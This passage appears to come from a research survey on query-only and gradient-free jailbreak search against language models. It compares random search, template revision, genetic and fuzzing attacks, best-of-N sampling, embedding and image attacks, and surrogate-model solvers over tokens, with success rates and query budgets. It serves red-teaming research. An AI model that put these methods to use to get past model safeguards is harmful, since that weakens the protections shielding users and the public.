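A direct search, such as one that tries random changes and keeps those that help, needs only a way to tell which of two inputs did better. Its supporters argue that comparing values works on any function, however rough, whereas a fitted model relies on nearby points having similar values. They also argue that the quality of the candidates matters more than the rule for choosing among them, so improving the candidates helps more than fitting a model.

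A synthetic example illustrates the first argument. Suppose a loss has the values 4, 3 and 2.5 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The quadratic through these points has its minimum at x = 2.5. A penalty of 100 that applies only at x = 0 changes the values to 104, 3 and 2.5. The new quadratic has its minimum near x = 1.5 and predicts a value of −9.8 there, even if the loss can never be negative. The penalty doesn't change the order of the three values, so a search that only compares values behaves as before.

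### Random local search

*Jailbreaking leading safety-aligned LLMs with simple adaptive attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes a random search that later attacks still build on. The search changes a few neighbouring tokens of a suffix at random and keeps the change if the model becomes more likely to begin its reply with an agreeable word. The attack also places the request inside a long template written by hand, which makes it hard to tell how much the random search contributes.

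*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS, an attack that drops the template and starts from random tokens. Each iteration, it calculates the loss for 1,024 random token swaps and keeps the best one. This is close to GCG without the gradient, so comparing the two shows how much GCG's gradient-based shortlist helps. On Llama 2 7B, with 20-token suffixes and about 250,000 loss evaluations each, the basic version of RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (± 4) and GCG on 45% (± 5).

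The difference is well within the margin of error. Hayase and colleagues' figures suggested that gradients save about a third of the evaluations on Vicuna. This experiment shows no sign of a larger benefit on Llama 2, a harder target. But it measured success only at the end of a fixed budget, so GCG may have reached its result sooner.

The full version of RAILS adds a stricter loss and a better way of choosing among the suffixes it has found. It reached 80% (± 2) in the same test. The table gives the best rates that Nurlanov and colleagues report on HarmBench requests.

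| Target | RAILS | Random search with template | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 90.2% | 82.0% | 43.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.7% | 95.0% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 78.0% | 80.5% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 100% | 87.8% | 78.0% |

These columns aren't a controlled comparison. The figures for the other two attacks come from earlier papers, and RAILS could try up to 20 suffixes per request. The RAILS percentages match counts out of 41 requests, so a difference of two or three points is one request.

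RAILS needs no gradients, but it needs many evaluations. Its first success came after an average of 173 iterations on Llama 2, 61 on Llama 3 and 12 on Vicuna. At 1,024 evaluations per iteration, that is about 177,000, 62,000 and 12,000 evaluations. Running that many is practical on the searcher's own computer, but through an API each evaluation would be a query.

For closed models, Nurlanov and colleagues therefore ran the search on several open models and sent only the finished suffixes to the target. The best rates were 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. The same set of open models did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but a different set did best on GPT-4 Turbo.

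### The gap between a low loss and a jailbreak

A response that starts by agreeing doesn't guarantee a jailbreak. In one sample that Nurlanov and colleagues published, Llama 2 agrees to a request and declines it in the same sentence.

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *TASO*, separate the two parts of the problem. Let A be the event that the answer opens agreeably. Then

P(success) = P(A) × P(success | A) + P(not A) × P(success | not A)

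The second product is usually small, because an answer that opens with a refusal seldom turns harmful. Minimising the target-phrase loss mainly raises P(A). On Llama 2 7B, with suffixes optimised for an agreeable first word, only 70% of the answers that opened agreeably were jailbreaks. At that rate, even a suffix that made every answer open agreeably would fail 30% of the time. When Wang and colleagues also optimised the text around the request, the share of agreeable openings that led to jailbreaks rose to 88%.

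RAILS narrows the gap in two ways, the first of which is a stricter loss. The ordinary loss can fall because a late token of the target phrase becomes more likely, even though the model would already have departed from the phrase before reaching that token. RAILS adds a large penalty for every token after the first departure, so the search has to get the early tokens right first. This makes the loss jump whenever the model's most likely token changes, much like the penalty in the synthetic example. A quadratic would fit such a loss badly, but a search that only compares values can still use it.

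The second is to keep a record of every suffix tried. At the end of the search, RAILS takes 100 of these suffixes and uses a judge to check the full answers they produce. Half are the suffixes with the lowest loss, and half come from randomly chosen iterations. On the open model, this mixture raised the success rate from about 78%, when choosing by loss alone, to 86%. The lowest-loss suffixes tend to be near-copies of one another, so they often fail together.

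Choosing from the record mattered far more than the stricter loss. RAILS still reached 77% with the ordinary loss, and 78% when it could send only one final suffix. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that closing the gap between loss and success matters more than access to gradients. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because they didn't give GCG the same selection step. GCG also evaluates many thousands of suffixes, and a judge could check a sample of them. The experiment does show that a search guided by loss often finds a working suffix and then discards it.

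### Fewer queries with a better template

TASO, an attack by Wang and colleagues, alternates between optimising a suffix and revising a template, starting with the suffix. If the attack fails, a second language model describes what went wrong in the target's answers, and TASO adds instructions to the template to prevent those failures. It optimises the suffix with gradients for open models and with random search on the API's log-probabilities for closed ones.

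| Target | Suffix search | Average queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, two versions | Random | 222 and 282 | 92% and 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Random | 205 | 80% |
| Qwen 7B | Gradient | 70 | 92% |
| Llama 2 7B | Gradient | 2,399 | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | Gradient | 5,396 | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | Gradient | 21,554 | 82% |

Wang and colleagues used 50 HarmBench requests per model, but only ten for GPT-4 Turbo, so the 80% for that model means eight successes. Even so, a few hundred queries is far fewer than the tens of thousands of evaluations RAILS usually needs.

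Much of the saving seems to come from the template. When Wang and colleagues kept the initial template fixed on Llama 3 8B and optimised only the suffix, success dropped from 88% to 10%, even though the search used almost nine times as many queries. On Llama 3.1 70B, however, the fixed template did better, with 100% success against 88%.

Changing the template without any suffix search never succeeded on the six Llama models tested, but it was limited to 45 queries per request, so a longer search might have done better. On Gemma 2 9B, the template alone reached an 88% success rate with an average of 14 queries, while the full attack needed 445 queries to reach 90%.

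### Genetic search, fuzzing and rewriting

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, combines parts of the best ones and randomly changes the results. *GAS-Leak-LLM* (Anifer, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) used one to look for a single suffix that works on many requests, with text-only access. The search ran for 100 generations of ten suffixes and tested each on 20 requests, for a total of about 20,000 queries. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 6.0% of 520 requests without a suffix and 19.6% with the best one. Qwen2.5 3B complied with 92.9% without a suffix, and the suffixes slightly lowered that rate.

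On Llama, suffixes built from random tokens reached 12.0%, while sentences that a language model composed around random common words produced the 19.6%. Changing how strongly the algorithm favoured the best suffixes had a smaller effect, with rates of 14.6% and 17.0%. These results fit the view that the choice of candidate suffixes matters more than the selection rule, although a universal suffix is harder to find than one for a single request.

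Fuzzing comes from software testing, where engineers feed a program many altered inputs until one breaks it. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuzzing attack called TriageFuzz. An open substitute model estimates which parts of a request are most likely to trigger a refusal, and an attacker model (a language model that writes inputs for the attack) rewrites those parts. The table compares TriageFuzz's success rates with those of three older text-only attacks, at 25 queries per request. GPTFuzz alters existing jailbreak templates. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites the request using a judge's score of the target's last answer. TAP extends PAIR by following several lines of rewriting and dropping the weak ones.

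| Target | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | TriageFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.0% | 29.5% | 48.5% | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0% | 67.5% | 76.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 80.5% |

On Gemma 7B, TriageFuzz reached a 90% success rate with 18 queries per request, compared with 62 for the best of the older attacks.

As published, TriageFuzz hardly uses the target's answers to guide its search. It stops after a success and continues after a refusal, but the substitute determines which candidates to develop and where to rewrite them. PAIR uses much more of the target's feedback and does worse. When Chen and colleagues chose the places to rewrite at random, success was lower at every budget from 10 to 25 queries. This is good evidence that well-chosen proposals help. However, the success rates depend on one automated judge,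 and rewriting can change a request's meaning, so some successes may be answers to milder questions.

Prompt optimisers, which developers use to refine the instructions they give a model, can serve the same purpose. They usually have a language model propose new versions based on earlier scores. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) ran three such optimisers to maximise a judge's danger score, from 0 to 1. They searched for a single system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The most effective optimiser, SIMBA, took at most four steps.

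| Target | Mean danger score before | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The judge that guided the search also produced the final scores, and Shamsi and colleagues checked only 25 of them by hand. They report neither success rates nor query counts, so their results can't be ranked against the other attacks. The attack also requires control of the system prompt, which API customers often have but users of a chat product usually don't.

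### When independent samples are enough

If good proposals matter so much, a searcher might not need to search at all. Suppose a source of prompts produces a working jailbreak with probability α each time. By the same calculation that Nguyen and colleagues used for repeated answers, the chance that at least one of N independent samples works is

P = 1 − (1 − α)ᴺ

To reach a 90% chance, the searcher needs N = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − α) samples, rounded up.

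| α | Samples for a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |
| 0.0001% | about 2.3 million |

In the attacks on image classifiers, BOBYQA used 51 queries to build its first model of each block. With α at 5%, 51 independent samples would have a 93% chance of including a success, so a surrogate would add little. With α at one in a million, all 51 samples would almost certainly fail, and a search that learns from failures would help much more.

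*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this formula to justify an attack that samples prompts for a desired answer. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily sample an answer to a given prompt but not a prompt for a given answer. A diffusion language model fills in a whole text over several rounds, so the attack can fix the harmful answer and have the model fill in a prompt that could have come before it. The attack needs no access to the target until the prompts are ready.

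The attack succeeded on every test request against Phi 4 Mini, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. On three versions of Llama 3 8B with extra training against attacks, its success rates were 98%, 100% and 88%, compared with 20%, 8% and 1% for GCG and 14%, 7% and 1% for PAIR.

The paper also gives conditions under which α isn't tiny. Let q be a reference distribution of prompts and answers, such as the text most models train on. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes. Suppose the sampling model's distribution of prompts given the wanted answer is within ε₁ of q's, and the target's distribution of answers is within ε₂ of q's for every prompt. A prompt succeeds if its expected harmfulness score, between 0 and 1, is at least τ. Let S be the set of prompts that score at least τ + ε₂ under q.

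Moving from q to the target lowers a prompt's expected score by at most ε₂, so every prompt in S succeeds on the target. The sampling model gives S at most ε₁ less probability than q does. Therefore

α ≥ q(S | wanted answer) − ε₁

If q assigns S a probability of 0.05 and ε₁ is 0.1, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Safety training also tends to increase ε₂, because it makes the target refuse prompts that people would answer in ordinary text. Sampling could still succeed for the reasons given, but testing is needed to find out whether α is large enough on a given target.

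### Why the simple formula is too optimistic

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests how well plain sampling works. In its attack, LIAR, a small language model such as GPT-2 adds up to 30 tokens to the end of the harmful request, and each version is sent to the target. The results of earlier attempts don't affect later ones. The table compares the measured success rates with those the formula would predict if every request had the same α.

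| Writer and target | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Formula | 100 attempts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Vicuna 7B | 12.6% | 53.1% | 74% | 97.1% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 7B | 32.9% | 40.3% | 98% | 41.4% | nearly 100% |
| GPT-2, Llama 2 7B | 0.65% | 2.3% | 6% | 3.9% | 48% |

The formula overestimates success in every row because α differs between requests. Extra attempts soon add little on an easy request, and they hardly help on one where α is close to zero. In the second row, Llama 2 Chat wrote better single attempts than GPT-2, but they kept succeeding on the same two-fifths of the requests. GPT-2's more varied text eventually worked on nearly all the requests.

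Variety in the prompts matters more here than variety in the answers. Sending each request unaltered to Vicuna 100 times succeeded for only 6.7% of requests. All these rates are probably too high, because Beetham and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

On Llama 2 7B, even 1,000 attempts per request raised the success rate only to 9.3%. On GPT-4.1, LIAR reached 36.5% with 100 attempts. Plain sampling therefore works well on weakly defended models but fails on many requests to better-defended ones.

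Beetham and colleagues also proved a bound for such best-of-N attacks, which draw N prompts and keep the best:

gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1)

Here ρ₀ is the writer's distribution of prompts, ρ* is an ideal attacker's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. The gap appears to vanish as N grows. However, the gap in the proof is in the average of log F, not in success rates, where F is the share of the writer's own prompts that score below a given prompt.

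A short calculation shows how little this promises. If no two prompts have the same score, the F values of N samples are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. The average logarithm of the largest one is

∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ ln u du = −1/N

With 100 samples this is −0.01, which puts the best sample in roughly the top 1% of what the writer produces. If one prompt in a million works, a prompt in the top 1% will almost always fail. The theorem guarantees that the best sample ranks high among the writer's prompts, not that it works, so it is compatible with the 9.3% on Llama 2.

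### Borrowed knowledge

The main objection to this work is that most of these attacks start with knowledge that a person or another model supplied. Andriushchenko and colleagues wrote their template by hand, TASO starts from an adapted version of it, and TriageFuzz relies on both an attacker model and a substitute. Their success therefore doesn't show that comparing candidates is a better search rule than fitting a model or following a gradient. The genetic algorithm started from random words, and its weak results support this objection.

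RAILS is the best counterexample, since it starts from random tokens and its basic version matches GCG. The comparison rule can therefore be competitive without a template, but only with a budget that few people could afford through an API.

An experiment by Beetham and colleagues gives some evidence of how much feedback adds to good proposals. It gave PAIR 90 queries per request against GPT-3.5, either as 90 independent attempts or as 30 attempts refined over three rounds. Independent attempts succeeded on 92.7% of requests and refined ones on 98.8%. Beetham and colleagues conclude that most of PAIR's success comes from sampling, and the share of individual queries that worked rose only from 6.5% to 7.2%. But the failure rate per request fell from 7.3% to 1.2%, so feedback helped with most of the requests that sampling alone couldn't solve.

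The same objection applies to fitted models, since GASP and QROA also use other language models. A fair test would give every search rule the same candidates and budget. Lee and colleagues did this with their fixed pools of sentences, where the surrogate clearly beat random choice. Good proposals can make a surrogate unnecessary when α is large. But the experiments on the attacks in this section don't test whether a surrogate would choose better from the same proposals when α is small.

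## Is prompt space smooth enough for a quadratic model?

Powell's solvers assume that the loss varies smoothly between the points they propose. This assumption fails at the input when an API accepts only actual tokens, because the solver cannot query points between tokens.

### What projection does to the loss

All the vectors that projection replaces with the same token form a region around that token, known as its cell. If P(x) is the token nearest to x and ℓ is the loss of a token, the solver sees the function

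f(x) = ℓ(P(x))

This function is constant within each cell and can jump at the border between two cells. *Dealing with Categorical and Integer-valued Variables in Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes the same effect in searches that round their variables to whole numbers, and notes that a standard Gaussian process can't model such flat regions.

A small example of how this affects NEWUOA has a suffix of one token, a vocabulary of five tokens and embeddings in the plane. The losses come from a smooth function that the searcher doesn't know, F(u, v) = (u − 2)² + v².

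| Token | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 4 |
| B | (2, 0) | 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | 8 |
| D | (−2, 0) | 16 |
| E | (0, −2) | 8 |

Token A's cell is the square where u and v both lie between −1 and 1. Suppose NEWUOA starts at A with a radius of 0.5. Its first five points all lie in the square, so the searcher sends token A five times and gets a loss of 4 each time. The fitted model is flat, with zero slopes and curvatures, so no step lowers it and the solver reduces its radius. The solver may replace points that are now too far away, but each replacement is another query for token A. It then stops and returns A, although the neighbouring token B has a loss of zero.

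The interpolation points are well placed, so poor geometry isn't the cause of the failure. The flat surrogate matches f exactly inside the cell, because f is constant there. The convergence theorem guarantees a point where the gradient is zero, and A is such a point.

The slope of F along u at A is −4, but the surrogate's fitted slope is 0, so the error is 4 at every radius inside the cell. A fully linear model must keep this error within κ₂Δ for a fixed κ₂. That would require κ₂ to be at least 8 at a radius of 0.5 and at least 80 at a radius of 0.05, so no fixed constant satisfies the bound at every radius. The bound fails because the solver can't evaluate F at the vectors it proposes.

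A larger radius helps, as the fitted slope and curvature along u show.

| Radius | Loss to the right and left of A | Fitted slope | Fitted curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 and 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0 and 16 | −5.33 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 0 and 16 | −4 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 and 16 | −2.67 | 0.89 |

At a radius of 2, the points coincide with the tokens and the model recovers F's slope and curvature exactly. At radii of 1.5 and 3, the model gets both the slope and the curvature wrong, but its lowest point still lies in B's cell.

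Around any token, the radius must therefore be at least half the distance to the nearest neighbouring token, because a smaller ball lies entirely inside the token's cell. In a 20-token suffix, a step spread evenly over all positions moves each token's vector by less than a quarter of the step's length, so it must be longer still to change any token.

Near a border, a small radius causes the opposite error. If the solver is at (0.99, 0) with a radius of 0.02, one of its points lies in B's cell and the others in A's. The fitted slope is −100, although the slope of F there is about −2. Halving the distances between the points doubles the fitted slope, because the jump stays the same size.

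A user could set NEWUOA's final radius above the smallest step that can change a token, but the convergence proofs rely on the radius shrinking. *Derivative-Free Bound-Constrained Optimization for Solving Structured Problems with Surrogate Models* proves that the radius in its method always tends to zero. Any solver with this property eventually takes steps too small to change a token.

### The smooth function underneath

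A supporter of model-based methods could reply that the loss is smooth before projection. The network is differentiable, which is why gradient attacks work, and F in the example was quadratic. On this view, the searcher only has to keep the points far enough apart.

This reply assumes that the function changes gently over the distance between tokens, and smoothness doesn't guarantee that. Add a ripple to the example:

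F₂(u, v) = (u − 2)² + v² + 2 sin(πu)

The ripple is zero at all five tokens, so F and F₂ give the same losses there and can't be distinguished by queries. But the slope at A is −4 for F, which points towards B, the best token, and about +2.3 for F₂, which points towards D, the worst.

The earlier error bounds give the same condition, that the model's prediction is reliable only for steps shorter than G/L, where G is the length of the gradient and L is the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. G/L is 2 for F at token A, the same as the distance between tokens, and about 0.1 for F₂.

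But the ripple harms a gradient method more than a surrogate. A quadratic fitted to the losses at the five tokens has a slope of −4 at A in both cases and leads to B. The fit uses no values between tokens, so the ripple doesn't affect it. This is an argument for fitting a model to queries even when exact gradients are available.

The surrogate still needs the losses of different tokens to follow a simple pattern. A quadratic that fits every token's loss would be little evidence of such a pattern, because with Gemma 4 E4B's embeddings a full quadratic over a single position has 3,280,641 coefficients, while the vocabulary has only 262,144 tokens. Unless the embeddings have some special arrangement, a quadratic can fit any set of losses, including random numbers. The surrogate is useful only if it can be fitted to a few hundred tokens and then predict the losses of the others, and only measurements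 can show whether it does.

### How similar are the scores of neighbouring prompts?

The closest published measurement concerns ordinary tasks. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used language models to improve system prompts on three benchmarks and recorded the accuracy of each prompt. They converted the prompts into embeddings and measured how quickly the similarity in accuracy fell with distance. Their measure, the semivariogram, is half the average squared difference in accuracy between pairs of prompts a given distance apart. From it, they fitted a correlation of the form

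ρ(d) = exp(−d/a)

Here a is the fitted range and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way and 1 for embeddings at right angles.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at d = 0.1 | Correlation at d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Operating everyday apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling financial entities | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

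The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in prompts' scores that can be predicted from a neighbour's score. At a distance of 0.1, this share is about 31% on the first task and 74% on the third. At 0.3, it is about 3% and 41%. Prompts close in meaning therefore have similar scores, but on two of the three tasks the similarity disappears quickly as distance grows.

The fitted curve is compatible with a smooth function. For vectors of length 1, cosine distance is half the square of the straight-line distance r, so the correlation equals exp(−r²/2a). The covariance function in the earlier Gaussian process example has the same form and describes very smooth functions. However, Zhu and colleagues chose this form before fitting the curve, and the data determined only its parameters. The fit also assigns measurement noise to a separate term, so the correlation between measured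 scores would be lower than the curve.

A jailbreak search has harder conditions. The prompts discussed above were whole system prompts, some thousands of tokens long, and each had been among the best in its search at some point. Accuracy was averaged over dozens to hundreds of examples, which smooths out abrupt changes in single answers. Literature searches found no comparable measurement of jailbreak losses for suffixes that differ by one token.

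*Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking* (2026), which concerns piano fingering, describes a method that could be used to test whether prompt space is smooth. The method takes small random steps through a space of real vectors, decodes each vector into a discrete solution and records the objective. It then measures ruggedness from the correlation between successive values, and neutrality from how often a small step leaves the value unchanged. A test on projected embeddings would need both measures, because correlation alone can make a flat function look smooth. In the five-token example, most tiny steps leave the loss unchanged, so the correlation is close to 1.

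The evidence for smoothness is better at the sentence level, where Lee and colleagues' surrogate clearly beat random choice, but that result is weak evidence about single tokens in a random-looking suffix.

### What survives the return to text

Researchers can use white-box attacks to measure how much of a solution found in embedding space survives when the searcher has to send text. Nothing survives in the most extreme case, the method in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the tokens of a harmful request in place and adjusts their embeddings by gradient descent. The method was tested on Vicuna 7B, Llama 2 7B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and an attack counted as successful only if two judges agreed that the answer was harmful. It succeeded on 72% to 79% of 520 AdvBench requests, compared with 8% to 38% for a version of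 GCG.

When the researchers projected the optimised embeddings onto the nearest tokens, they got back the original request, word for word, on every model, because each vector was still closest to its original token. The researchers present this as an advantage, since the visible text doesn't change. But an attacker with only an API loses the whole gain, because they can send only text, and the text is the original request.

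The experiment also shows how much the loss can vary inside a cell, since small changes to the embeddings that no text can express can turn a refusal into a harmful answer while the visible text stays the same. An optimiser moving freely through embeddings can therefore find good solutions that are useless as text, which fits the failure of both continuous-space methods in Zou and colleagues' test of GCG. The experiment doesn't show that every solution lies inside the starting cells, because the attack penalises movement away from the original embeddings.

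*LARGO* (Li, Wang and Mao, 2025) uses a better method of turning vectors into text than nearest-token projection. It optimises a suffix of 200 vectors by gradient descent, then has the target model put them into words. If the resulting text fails, the attack converts it back into embeddings and repeats the process, for at most 15 rounds. The table gives success rates on 200 AdvBench requests.

| Source of the text | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Phi 3 4B |
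|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised vectors | 42.0% | 51.0% | 79.0% |
| Random vectors | 2.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |

The random vectors are a useful control because the model turned them into readable paragraphs too. The difference between the rows shows that something from the optimisation carries over into the text. However, these rates are based on keywords. By StrongREJECT's criteria, the rate on Llama 2 7B was 28.0%.

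Translating the vectors into text still loses much of the information. Successful attacks took 6.4 rounds on average, so the first translation usually failed. The paper gives no success rate for the vectors before translation, which would have measured the loss directly. Success on Llama 2 7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token ones, perhaps because a longer text can preserve more of what the vectors encode.

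In *CCJA*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) searched a space that another model had learnt from text. They converted a readable prefix into the hidden vectors of a masked language model (one trained to fill in missing words), altered those vectors, and used the model's output layer to turn the result back into tokens. A term in the loss kept the text close to the original prefix. As judged by Llama Guard, the attack succeeded on 73.7% of requests to Llama 3 8B, compared with 51.2% for GCG. On Llama 2 7B, it succeeded on 61.7%, compared with 65.2% for GCG.

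During optimisation, CCJA feeds the target a weighted blend of tokens, which changes smoothly and so has a gradient. An API doesn't accept blends, but a solver limited to queries could still search such a learnt space, as Maus and colleagues' attack did with token embeddings and GASP's surrogate did with vectors that each represent a whole suffix. The solver could keep Powell's quadratic and trust region, but not the convergence guarantee, because a decoder that always turns the same vector into the same text can produce only finitely many texts of a given length. The loss is therefore again constant within each cell of vectors that decode to the same text. The hope is that neighbouring cells decode to texts with similar meanings.

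### Images are nearly continuous

Models that accept pictures as well as text give an attacker an input for which projection hardly matters. A pixel's brightness normally has 256 levels per colour, and the step from one level to the next is small. Chen, Wang and Wei (2024), in *Zer0-Jack*, therefore left the harmful request unchanged and optimised an accompanying picture. Their attack estimates gradients from pairs of queries:

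ĝ = u × [loss(x + λu) − loss(x − λu)] / 2λ

Here x is the picture, u is a random direction of length 1, and λ is a small distance. The attack needs score access because it uses the target-phrase loss. If the loss rises along u, the attack moves the picture in the opposite direction.

A 224 × 224 pixel picture in three colours has 150,528 values, and a single random direction reveals little about a gradient with that many coordinates. The attack therefore works on one 32 × 32 pixel patch at a time, which has 3,072 values. In n dimensions, the typical cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient is about 1/√n, which is 0.018 for a patch and 0.0026 for the whole picture. One pass over all 49 patches takes 98 queries.

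The table compares this attack with one that uses exact gradients. The first three rows cover 100 harmful requests, and the last three cover 168 text-image pairs from another collection.

| Target | Request with a black picture | Estimated gradients | Exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 11% | 95% | 93% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0% | 90% | 91% |
| INF-MLLM1 | 0% | 88% | 86% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 44.0% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
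| LLaVA 1.5 | 11.9% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| INF-MLLM1 | 19.6% | 96.4% | 97.6% |

The first row is better evidence of what the search adds than the 98.2%, even though that is the highest rate, because MiniGPT-4 already complied with 44% of the requests in the second collection. All the differences between estimated and exact gradients are within the margin of error. The version with exact gradients changed the whole image at once. When that version worked patch by patch, as Zer0-Jack does, it did better than Zer0-Jack.

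On GPT-4o, the attack raised the success rate from 30% with a handwritten text prompt alone to 69%, for about $0.80 per request. Chen, Wang and Wei say the attack would need far more iterations without such a prompt.

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, tried to make a single picture that works with many requests, which is a harder task. Their attack, ZO-SPSA, perturbs the whole picture at once and uses only the sign of each estimated slope. It optimised the picture on 66 requests, using up to 50,000 forward passes. On 100 new requests, people judged the attack successful 83% of the time with InstructBLIP, 73% with LLaVA and 60% with MiniGPT-4.

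Projection can be a problem even with image inputs. The attack's probes changed pixel values by about 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one brightness level if the scale runs from 0 to 1, as the paper's limits on the changes suggest. An ordinary image file would round both probes to the same picture, making the estimated gradient zero. The researchers could avoid this rounding because they ran the models themselves. Through an API that accepts only image files, the probes would have to be larger.

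Neither attack fits a surrogate model, so these results don't test Powell's method directly. But they show that a search using only loss values can match one using exact gradients when the input is nearly continuous. On text, having to send real tokens seems to be a larger obstacle than the missing gradient. The comparison is imperfect because the open targets had weak defences and safety training often focuses less on pictures than on text.

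### Keeping a quadratic over discrete choices

The smallest fix is to record each value at the embedding of the token the searcher sent, instead of at the vector the solver proposed. In the five-token example, starting with a radius of 1.5 would then give the exact slope and curvature, because the solver would use the points' true distance from A, which is 2 units. The 2018 paper on integer variables makes a similar change for Gaussian processes. It rounds inside the covariance function, so the surrogate treats all points in a cell as the same point.

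The solver must then also choose its next point from the tokens. *Derivative-free optimization methods* describes an extension of BOBYQA by Newby and Ali (2015) that minimises its quadratic subject to bounds and integer constraints. This keeps nearly all of Powell's method, but the trust-region subproblem becomes much harder, though solving it uses no queries. Del Pia (2024), in *The Mixed Integer Trust Region Problem*, notes that minimising a general quadratic over the integer points in an ellipsoid is strongly NP-hard. His algorithm can get as close to the best solution as the user likes, but it runs in polynomial time only when the number of integer variables is fixed.

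Another option is to use a surrogate whose strict local minima all have integer values for the integer variables. *Black-box Mixed-Variable Optimisation using a Surrogate Model that Satisfies Integer Constraints* (2020) builds a piecewise-linear surrogate that bends only at chosen positions, and proves that it has this property. An ordinary continuous solver can then minimise the surrogate without rounding.

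Tokens, however, aren't numbers. Token 500 doesn't lie between tokens 499 and 501 in any useful sense, so a model over token numbers would be meaningless. A pairwise model avoids this by giving each choice its own coefficient:

Q(s) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ(sᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼ(sᵢ, sⱼ)

The terms aᵢ correspond to the slopes in Powell's quadratic, and the terms bᵢⱼ correspond to its cross terms. BOCS, which Baptista and Poloczek published in 2018, fits such a model to yes-or-no variables and favours fits in which most coefficients are near zero.

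The number of coefficients depends on how many candidate tokens there are for each position. With two candidates at each of 20 positions, the model has 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 coefficients, and with ten candidates it has 15,571. With Gemma's whole vocabulary, the pairs alone need about 1.3 × 10¹³. A pairwise model is therefore practical only after the candidates have been narrowed by other means, such as a substitute model. It also omits interactions among three or more tokens, which may matter in a suffix that works as a phrase.

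Casmopolitan, which Wan and colleagues published in 2021, uses a discrete trust region that limits how many variables each step can change, a count called the Hamming distance. For a suffix, the radius is the maximum number of tokens that can change. This keeps the search near inputs whose losses are known, but the radius can't usefully fall below 1, and a radius of 1 still allows about 5.2 million suffixes. The convergence proof relies on a radius that can keep shrinking, so it doesn't carry over.

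*ILP-BO* (2026) uses the same distance to force the search to explore. It minimises its surrogate by integer programming and requires each candidate to differ from all previous ones in at least a set number of variables. A trust region instead keeps the search where the surrogate is most likely to be right.

### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

A searcher can also make the problem truly smooth by optimising the probability of choosing each token. The new objective is the average loss of the suffixes drawn from this distribution. Suppose there are two positions with a choice of A or B at each, and the losses are 1 for AA, 3 for AB, 3 for BA and 0 for BB. If p and q are the probabilities of B at the two positions, the average loss is

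J(p, q) = 1 + 2p + 2q − 5pq

This is an exact quadratic on a square, the kind of problem BOBYQA accepts. Its minimum is 0, at p = q = 1, where the distribution always produces BB. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so moving to probabilities never creates a false optimum between tokens.

*Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization* (2022) uses this idea to choose the next query. It averages the formula that ranks candidates, such as expected improvement, rather than the target's loss. According to *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences* (2026), the method's inventors proved that maximising this average is equivalent to maximising the original formula over the discrete choices. Every sample is a valid input, so the method needs no projection.

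If the average J were taken directly over the target's outputs, it would satisfy the smoothness assumptions behind Powell-type methods. But each value of J would need many queries, and estimating it from a sample would add noise. With 20 positions, J is a polynomial of degree up to 20, so a quadratic no longer fits it exactly. Covering the full vocabulary would also require about 5.2 million probabilities, a hundred times the number of variables in the embeddings.

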